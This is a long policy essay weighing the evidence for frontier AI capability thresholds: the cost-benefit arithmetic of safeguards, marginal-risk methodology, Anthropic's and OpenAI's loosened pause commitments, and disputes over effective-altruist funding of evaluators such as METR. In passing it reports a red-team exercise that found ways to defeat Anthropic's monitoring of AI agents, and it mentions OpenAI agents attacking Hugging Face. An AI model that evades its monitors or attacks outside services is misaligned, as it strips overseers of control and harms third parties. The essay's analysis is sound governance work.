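A path to harm is better evidence when researchers can break it into steps and test each one. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of four stages and a 10% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of completing all five is about 0.6%. If a model raises the weak stage to 50%, the total rises to about 3%, five times as high. But suppose one of the other stages really has a one-in-a-thousand chance,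 because it takes hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. The model still makes success five times as likely, but the new total is only about one in 16,000. The tests therefore have to identify the stage that most limits success, as well as show that a model helps with at least one stage.

AI self-improvement is further from meeting this standard. OpenAI included it partly because rapid progress might have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is a reason for concern but hardly describes how the harm would occur.

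### What a safeguard has to prevent to pay for itself

Let C be the yearly cost of a safeguard, L the loss from a catastrophe, r the share of that loss the safeguard prevents, and p the yearly probability of the catastrophe without it. The safeguard pays for itself if p × r × L is greater than C, so the two sides would have to settle whether p is greater than C/(rL).

Suppose, for illustration, that C is $200 million, r is 0.5 and L is $1 trillion. The safeguard is then worth its cost if p is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If lost benefits raise C to $20 billion, p has to exceed 4%, or one in 25. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 1% should accept the safeguard at the lower cost and reject it at the higher one.

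The loss, L, matters less to this dispute than C or p. If L were $200 billion, near the bottom of what OpenAI counts as severe, both break-even points would rise fivefold, but the two values of C are a hundred times apart and estimates of p can differ by even more. The historical record can't determine p, since an event with a yearly chance of 0.04% would happen on average once in 2,500 years.

The value of C depends on whose costs one counts. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, or $200 million for every $1 billion. A company can find that figure in its accounts. Accelerationists also want to count what everyone else loses. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture only 2% of a technology's value. By that estimate, a safeguard that cost a company $200 million in profit would cost society $10 billion, and the break-even probability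 would be 2%. This multiplication makes sense for a safeguard that keeps everyone from using a model, but much less sense for extra computing or a filter that affects a small part of biology.

The developers have not published figures that would settle this. Anthropic's February report called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, "but with substantial uncertainty". A reader cannot tell whether "very low" is above or below 0.04%. The company also concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", citing the good it could do by remaining a leading developer, but it gave no figures that a critic could use to check that benefit.

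A deeper objection is that this kind of calculation can justify anything, because a large enough L makes up for any p, however small. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed thief persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an enormous reward. The victim doubts the promise, but the thief can always increase the reward until paying has the higher expected value.

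The case for weapons thresholds can be made with the probabilities in dispute, between 0.04% and 4%, which are of the size that people insure against. It does not need tiny probabilities or unlimited losses. With L fixed at $1 trillion and r at 0.5, a one-in-a-million yearly risk would justify spending only $500,000. Very remote possibilities give little guidance about what to do because they exist on both sides, since a delayed model might have been the one that stopped some other catastrophe.

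This reply is less convincing for sabotage and AI research. The feared loss there may include human extinction, which some people consider far worse than any financial loss, and nobody has a good way to estimate the probability p. The case for early action here needs a threat model whose steps researchers can test, because the size of the loss cannot make up for the lack of such a model.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

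Anthropic changed how much it was willing to give up for these reasons. It had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge because it worried about pausing alone. It now says it will follow its most demanding recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

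Anthropic loosened its own rule to guard against a danger that it acknowledged had not yet arisen but thought likely enough to prepare for. It gives the same kind of reason for safeguards.

The case against waiting for harm still holds when a competitor is reckless, because that doesn't make a pathogen any less deadly. But if rivals release equally dangerous models, that lowers r, the share of the loss that one company can prevent. Anthropic would then give up as much by pausing as before but prevent less harm. However, a company that only disliked losing customers would make the same change and could give the same explanation.

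Anthropic kept its plans for known chemical and biological weapons unconditional and attached conditions only to its most burdensome promises. This suggests that it considers the reasons for early action binding when the burden is moderate, but negotiable when acting on them would mean falling behind competitors.

GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Both can be right, since the new policy may describe the company's behaviour more accurately and people may still have good reason to trust its next promise less.

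Anthropic has since accepted some delays that the policy did not require. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no incident had prompted the training delay. This counts against the view that Anthropic acts early only when doing so costs it nothing. But the company had kept releasing models that autumn, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs, though it suggests that investors were not alarmed.

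*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the pause but still described stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for laws that would slow every developer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi judged that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

OpenAI's commitments have similar limits. Since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The company has also accepted delays. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new requirements were slowing releases. On the day of Amodei's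 essay, OpenAI published its own, which called the September pause in training "a real competitive cost" (as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports) and asked for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Sacks would call such a request regulatory capture, but a company would also want shared standards if it believed its own reasons for caution and would fall behind by acting on them alone.

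## The view that marginal risk should be measured first

Many researchers and writers on technology accept that criminals or terrorists could do great damage with AI, but doubt much of the evidence for catastrophic risk. Before anyone restricts a model, they want to know how the harm would happen and how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Several favour audits, liability and independent testing, and few want faster AI development for its own sake.

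### The method in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explained how to make this comparison for open-weight models. They adapted their method from computer security, where analysts describe an attacker before choosing defences. The table applies their six steps to a novice who wants to use a known pathogen, much like the attacker in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

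| Step | What the analyst has to establish | The novice with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Someone with a science degree and no state backing downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards |
| Existing risk | How likely the harm is without the model | The same person can already read about pandemic pathogens online and in textbooks |
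| Existing defences | What people already do to prevent the harm | DNA suppliers screen orders; police and intelligence services look for plots |
| Added risk | How much the model raises the risk, given the two previous steps | Researchers compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet, in practical work as well as in writing |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or better defences could offset the added risk | More suppliers could screen orders, and sellers could track dangerous materials |
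| Assumptions | What has to remain true for the conclusion to hold | Models do not become much better at guiding laboratory work |

Kapoor and colleagues warned against stopping at the first of their six steps. An open-weight model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet, and two early studies had found no significant difference in access to the information an attacker would need. They also suspected that information was not the main barrier to an attack. When they checked a 2023 biosecurity analysis against the six steps, they found that it did not address four: the existing risk, evidence of added risk, the ease of defence, and the assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined were incomplete. They considered those studies insufficient to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

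The method's results aren't always reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. But they rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open-weight models had made much easier to produce. Such images had already harmed people, and the available defences were poor.

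The fifth step can mislead a careless analyst into concluding that a model added no risk. Suppose that 50 people a year attempt a biological attack and one in a thousand succeeds, which gives 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. A model that doubles the success rate raises the figure to 0.10. If better DNA screening then stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded, the figure returns to 0.05. With the same screening and no model, it would have been 0.025, so the model still accounts for half of the remaining risk.

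The choice of baseline can also hide risk. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, together they multiply it by about 2.6, even though each looks almost harmless compared with the one before.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot weigh a model's benefits against its added risk and covers only dangers already identified. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. The method is therefore easier to apply to the biology and cyber thresholds than to Anthropic's autonomy threshold. No older tool sabotages its owner unprompted, so the nearest baseline for autonomy may be a disloyal employee.

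### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities and "normal technology"

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have made a broader case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they dismissed attempts to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they wrote, in a passage quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). A July 2024 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* calls such probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy" and the practice of estimating them "pseudo-quantification".

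Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts the risk of human extinction with child mortality in London. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his calculation, but nobody can calculate the risk of human extinction this way because there is no record of past cases.

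This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for extinction. It is a weaker objection to capability thresholds, because a company can repeat a test of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. But the company still needs some estimate of how often people would attempt an attack, because a safeguard's break-even point depends on it. Expressing that estimate in words instead of a number, as Anthropic did with "very low but not negligible", doesn't make it more reliable. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem either, because a company that releases a model without safeguards is also assuming that the risk is small.

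Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because businesses have to build products and reorganise work around them.

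That slowness does not protect against misuse, as the two conceded in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI. They wrote that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. The "normal technology" argument is about jobs and growth, so it is not a reason to ignore weapons thresholds.

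Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that even developers do not know what abilities a new model will have, and that this could justify governments in blocking dangerous releases. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary", and so in need of stronger justification, if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. A company's own threshold acts on anticipated harm and partly restricts people who are not responsible for it, since its filters also inconvenience honest customers, but it does not bypass government processes. Their case is therefore stronger against compulsory licensing than against Anthropic's filters. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time.

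They put most of their hope in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments can already make the practical steps of a biological attack harder by screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. They estimate that restrictions on models gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones.

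In a March 2024 essay, they had put the objection to restricting models more bluntly, comparing making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The same virology answer may help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist, and nobody can tell which by testing the model. Developers partly accept this when they vet users and exempt trusted laboratories from the filters.

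Narayanan and Kapoor have become somewhat more worried about cyber operations. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI might upset that balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They also accepted that limits on access might help in the short run. This change is a good argument for the sixth step of the method, because analysts who have written down their assumptions can see when they need to reassess the risk.

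They largely admit that their preference for resilience has a practical weakness. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they describe the US federal government as bad at providing all three. A company can add a filter without waiting for Congress. A filter that delays an attacker by a few months may be worth having while resilience remains mostly a plan, but it also gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

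They have not dismissed the larger risks. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them. But he sees many bottlenecks between a new ability and a large effect. In an August 2026 essay, the two drew on a pair of case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, a claim relevant to another of the developers' thresholds.

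### Two arguments about pathways

The Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (November 2026) approaches the subject from environmental policy. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They recommend examining how a catastrophe would happen and what assumptions lie behind any estimate of its probability.

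They apply this to a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation tried to rule out ways that AI might cause human extinction. RAND rejected nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but considered it plausible that an AI could secretly manufacture enough greenhouse gas to do so. They ask why an AI that could take over factories to heat the planet could not also make more warheads. The criticism is fair because the two conclusions depend on different assumptions about what the AI can build. But the inconsistency could equally mean that RAND dismissed the nuclear scenario too quickly.

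The writers also argue that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived, so extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. They accept that governments, criminals and other groups could use AI tools to do "terrible damage", and that the technology is creating new risks, but they reject the idea of a machine with its own motives. Their views are therefore fairly close to the developers' on biology and cyber operations, but much further from them on autonomy.

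Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made a related argument in a September 2026 open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a debate about AI. In a passage that Alexander quoted in his reply, Pinker argued that an intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander responded that Pinker had doubted the progress of language models in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that each time the next models overcame the failures he or his allies had pointed to. Alexander therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level.

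The record is a strong reason not to predict what models will be unable to do. Pinker admits that he underestimated them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter. But Alexander's examples concern reasoning and knowledge that a written test can measure, and they do not remove the need for experiments. However clever a model is, somebody has to look in the dish to see whether a culture has grown. The novice with a pathogen has to do the practical work himself, but he can describe a failed attempt to the model and ask what went wrong. Only a trial in a real laboratory can show how much the advice helps.

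Pinker returned to the dispute in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He began with the biological attack that ends *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write, and noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Nobody has measured the steps in the attack scenario, but it would probably still meet OpenAI's loosely worded "plausible" criterion.

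Pinker takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. The Chinese report describes his remedy as careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, legal responsibility and human control. A developer could adopt most of these measures without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

### The case against waiting for the measurements

Measuring marginal risk takes time, and models change while researchers do it. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to help.

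Casper and colleagues think that a high bar of proof makes the second mistake more likely. They argue that companies disclose selectively and that researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and engineers disregarded warnings partly because of those successes.

They add that industries have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation, and compare recent statements about AI with 1965 testimony on tobacco. The tobacco comparison is a reason to examine motives, but it is a weaker guide to the evidence, because by 1965 researchers had already linked smoking to large numbers of deaths. Ozone depletion, which they also mention, is a closer match because scientists predicted it before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

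Casper and colleagues also criticize a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. They object that five of the authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. They also call the article's milestones, which include research on marginal risk, too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 others argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

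On that point the two groups largely agree. The 2024 article already called for a registry of models, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues propose 15 such goals, most of which would require companies to document something, such as their risk assessments, or would give outsiders access to the documents. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, dismisses panic about extinction but also asks Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents in confidence.

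Casper and colleagues separate "process" rules, which govern how developers work, from "substantive" rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information with little burden. They concede that a lack of evidence can also be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. Capability thresholds combine both kinds of rule, since they involve testing a model and publishing the results, which is process, and blocking a biologist's question, which is substantive. The argument therefore supports Anthropic's tests and reports more firmly than its filters.

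The remaining dispute is mainly about what to do before the measurements are good enough. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks. Since the research has to start again with every new model, that condition might never be met. Kapoor and colleagues are less absolute, but they also want policymakers to consider further intervention only after researchers have reduced the uncertainty. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of marginal risk will remain partly speculative.

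Neither side has said how much added risk would justify stronger measures. Kapoor and colleagues would consider them if the risk proved "significant enough to warrant concern", which might mean one extra attack in ten years or one in a thousand years.

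## Whether effective-altruist money shaped the thresholds

Public records support part of the accelerationists' first premise, that people already worried about AI produced the thresholds. Effective altruists funded the research centre where the idea of thresholds developed and invested early in the company that first adopted it. But they influenced the thresholds for autonomy and AI research much more than those for weapons, which governments had worried about for decades.

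### From ARC Evals to the company frameworks

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In early 2023 the team piloted tests of whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, the team announced on September 19, 2023 that it would leave ARC, and a week later it described the basic components of a "responsible scaling policy". It renamed itself METR that December.

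Anthropic's first policy also appeared on September 19, before ARC Evals published its general description. Anthropic's announcement nonetheless credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework and helping to design the tests for autonomy.

Governments then helped spread the format. In October 2023 the British government recommended "responsible capability scaling" to AI companies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks. By February 2025 METR's list of published policies included those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, an Emirati company. METR stayed involved, and in Painter (2025), *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy director discussed his team's part in setting the thresholds that trigger security measures.

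Holden Karnofsky made the best-known public case for the format. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which directs the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 he wrote two papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* used a model that could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction as its main example. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed abilities that should trigger such commitments, including helping non-experts with biological weapons and automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by then, so Karnofsky was explaining and promoting an existing practice.

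An earlier version of METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page described Karnofsky as Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and an unpaid adviser to METR. It also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR now lists him as a former adviser, and he works at Anthropic.

### What the money paid for

Open Philanthropy's best-known early grant in this field was $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Amodei's sister.

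ARC received much less. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for it in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records a further $1.25 million over two years. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for most of these grants. Both grants were for general support, so they helped sustain the organisation that housed ARC Evals, but neither grant page mentions scaling policies.

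SecureBio, which develops defences against pandemics and tests what AI models know about virology, received a three-year grant of $4 million in November 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*. The same page lists $3.43 million for a programme that looks for new pathogens by genetic sequencing. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Biosecurity Research* lists another $1.42 million for work on the risks of advanced biotechnology. The grants specifically for AI were much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how groups of experts did on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and $18,550 for an online display of models' scores. General support can also pay for AI work, so the AI grants understate how much of it the foundation made possible.

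The RAND Corporation received the most of the three. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million given in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million given that October. Good Ventures' 2024 and May 2025 pages each add $2.5 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and, on an unknown date, $14 million for biosecurity. These six gifts total $41 million. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend them at his discretion, and some of the money went to a graduate school and to research on China. The US government remains RAND's main funder.

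The investments in Anthropic were far larger than these grants. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the movement's biggest donors and later convicted of fraud, led the second round, of $580 million, in 2022. The strongest version of the first premise is therefore that effective altruists helped finance the developer that introduced thresholds.

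None of these grant pages shows a funder asking for a particular threshold or finding. Donors could still have influenced the thresholds by choosing whom to support. A foundation that thinks AI may cause a catastrophe will tend to pay researchers who think so too, and those researchers will look for the dangers they expect. That can affect which risks get a test and a threshold.

### The charge against METR

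Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" revived the argument about money on September 12, 2026. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it whatever other companies did.

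Two days later Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that METR depends on the value of Anthropic shares that Moskovitz had put into Good Ventures. The same donors pay for journalism about AI risk through the Tarbell Center, and Bass took this to mean that they were selling both the problem and the solution. He concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

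*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes a more careful case and concludes that METR is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR accepts no cash from AI companies but does accept free use of their models for research, which would otherwise cost it millions of dollars. Some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, by METR's own account, and METR shares a building with some of them. METR also lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor, so Anthropic can ask it to leave.

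METR agreed with part of this long before the dispute. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. In his comparison with banking, Amodei claimed more for METR than it had.

METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it tries to have a broad range of independent funders, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That rule used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and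 supplied less than half of its funding.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the Anthropic shares did not literally go to his organisation. Moskovitz said that his foundation held all of them and that they brought him no personal benefit. Both replies are compatible with the main worry that a foundation with Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

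Bass's figures are less well supported than his description of the relationships. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8% of that is $7.7 billion. Bass uses this upper limit as the value of the holding. He also wrote that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. Adding the full $7.7 billion would make the shares about 43% of the total. The proportion could be higher if the foundation has since sold or given away other assets, but Bass has not shown that it is over half.

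The link between those shares and METR is also indirect. SE Gyges traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and suspected that the money was meant for METR from the start. METR announced on August 14 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so if the $10 million is part of that sum, it is about a seventh of the total. An earlier large gift came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for joint work with RAND, including $17 million for METR.

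| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR has personal ties to Anthropic | Documented | METR disclosed Karnofsky's marriage and its staff's friendships |
| METR receives free access to companies' models | Documented | Barnes acknowledged it |
| Coefficient Giving paid for a RAND programme that funds METR | Reported | SE Gyges traced the payment |
| Coefficient Giving intended that money for METR | Inferred | SE Gyges "can't prove" it |
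| The foundation's Anthropic shares are worth over $7 billion | Inferred | Bass used Forbes's upper limit |
| Those shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unverified | The tax filing does not name Anthropic |
| METR softens its findings to protect the shares | Unverified | Bass's post cites no altered finding |

METR's published work offers a small test of the last claim. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also found several. A group protecting Anthropic's share price might have kept quiet about the first set. Two exercises are too few to rule out a subtler bias, such as gentler wording or a gentler choice of what to examine.

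The wider network may become more dependent on AI companies' fortunes. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in alongside METR after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the foundation had helped Redwood get started. He expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Even an honest evaluator can find it hard to publish a report that would shrink its donors' fortunes, so Bass's general point is worth taking seriously, though he has not proved his specific accusation.

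Bass's accusation does not fit easily with the accelerationist complaint that thresholds are too strict. An evaluator who wanted to protect Anthropic's sales would play down what the company's models could do, so that they stayed below the thresholds and Anthropic could release them with fewer safeguards. Bass avoids an outright contradiction by arguing that the network exaggerates the danger of AI in general and goes easy on Anthropic. But that would make METR's individual reviews too lenient, which is a reason for more outside scrutiny of Anthropic's models. SE Gyges wants a regulator with legal powers to provide that scrutiny.

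METR mostly studies AI agents, so its work also has little to do with the weapons thresholds. Even if all its findings were worthless, the case for Anthropic's biology filters would be much the same.

METR received wider access in October, but still on Anthropic's terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Protos had reported in September that the agreement would last eight weeks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. The company aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them. An evaluator with public funding would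 answer Bass's objection better than any policy METR could adopt by itself.

### How far to discount research with shared funders

In November 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, made a more damaging criticism than either of these. *Propaganda or Science: A Look at Open Source AI and Bioterrorism Risk* traced the citations behind claims that open-weight models would help bioterrorists. The citations led to papers that showed chatbots could supply alarming information but did not compare people who used a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Many of these papers came from groups that Open Philanthropy supported, as did the policy papers that cited them.

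One of the early papers came from a class at MIT. Students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and some advice on how to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots had added. Kapoor and colleagues later raised the same objection to the field as a whole.

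The shared funding made this flaw worse, because readers could mistake several papers from one network for independent confirmation. Suppose a study is twice as likely to report a danger if the danger is real as if it is not. Four independent studies that all report the danger would raise a reader's odds from even to 16 to 1. If all four share a mistake that would have led them to report the danger anyway, they may deserve little more weight than one study, which would raise the odds to 2 to 1. Knowing about the common funder gives readers a reason to check whether the papers also share assumptions.

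That reader still has to look at the methods. The MIT class needed a comparison group using the internet, and leaving it out would have been just as serious a flaw whoever had paid. Organizations that took effective altruist money also did not always publish alarming results. In January 2024, after accepting $16 million of these gifts, RAND published an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, a very unwelcome result for such a funder.

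Effective-altruist funding is therefore a reason to discount mainly the judgements that outsiders cannot check. Groups with other funders can repeat a trial that has a control group. An expert's impression that a model "could significantly help" a novice is much harder to repeat, so the expert's background matters more there.

### Threat models from outside the network

Someone would probably have worried that AI could help people make biological weapons even if effective altruist donors had never taken an interest in AI. Governments agreed to ban such weapons in 1972, about four decades before effective altruism had a name. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, then killed people with the nerve agent sarin. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research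 Council listed seven kinds of biological experiment that needed review because they could be misused.

This older work only partly supports the AI threat model. Specialists who studied Aum and the Soviet weapons programme stressed how often projects failed because their members lacked hands-on skill, which is also the sceptics' main point about chatbots. The work establishes that the goal of a biological attack is real and that lack of expertise has been a barrier, but not whether a language model lowers that barrier.

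More recent threat models come from governments and from companies with little connection to effective altruism. The table lists the dangers in each threat model and any overlap in people or money with the movement.

| Source | Dangers it names | Overlap with the effective altruist network |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control | The state pays for it, but its 2023 forerunner worked with ARC Evals and had Christiano on its advisory board |
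| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | The state pays for it, but Christiano was head of AI safety at its predecessor |
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | METR sent suggestions, but the administration was hostile to the movement |
| Meta (February 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Little evident in funding; Meta had signed the Seoul commitments |
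| Microsoft (February 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Little evident in funding; Microsoft had signed the Seoul commitments |
| xAI (2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, runs a centre that Open Philanthropy funded; xAI has used SecureBio's virology test |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse; loss of control | Its partner, Concordia AI, has a founder formerly affiliated with an effective altruist research centre in Oxford |

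The British institute's judgment is weaker evidence than its official status suggests. Its forerunner recruited from a small field where many experts had taken effective altruist money or worked with people who had. The forerunner also had access to the intelligence services. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board with Christiano. The institute's agreement with Anthropic on biology is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between two groups that had never met.

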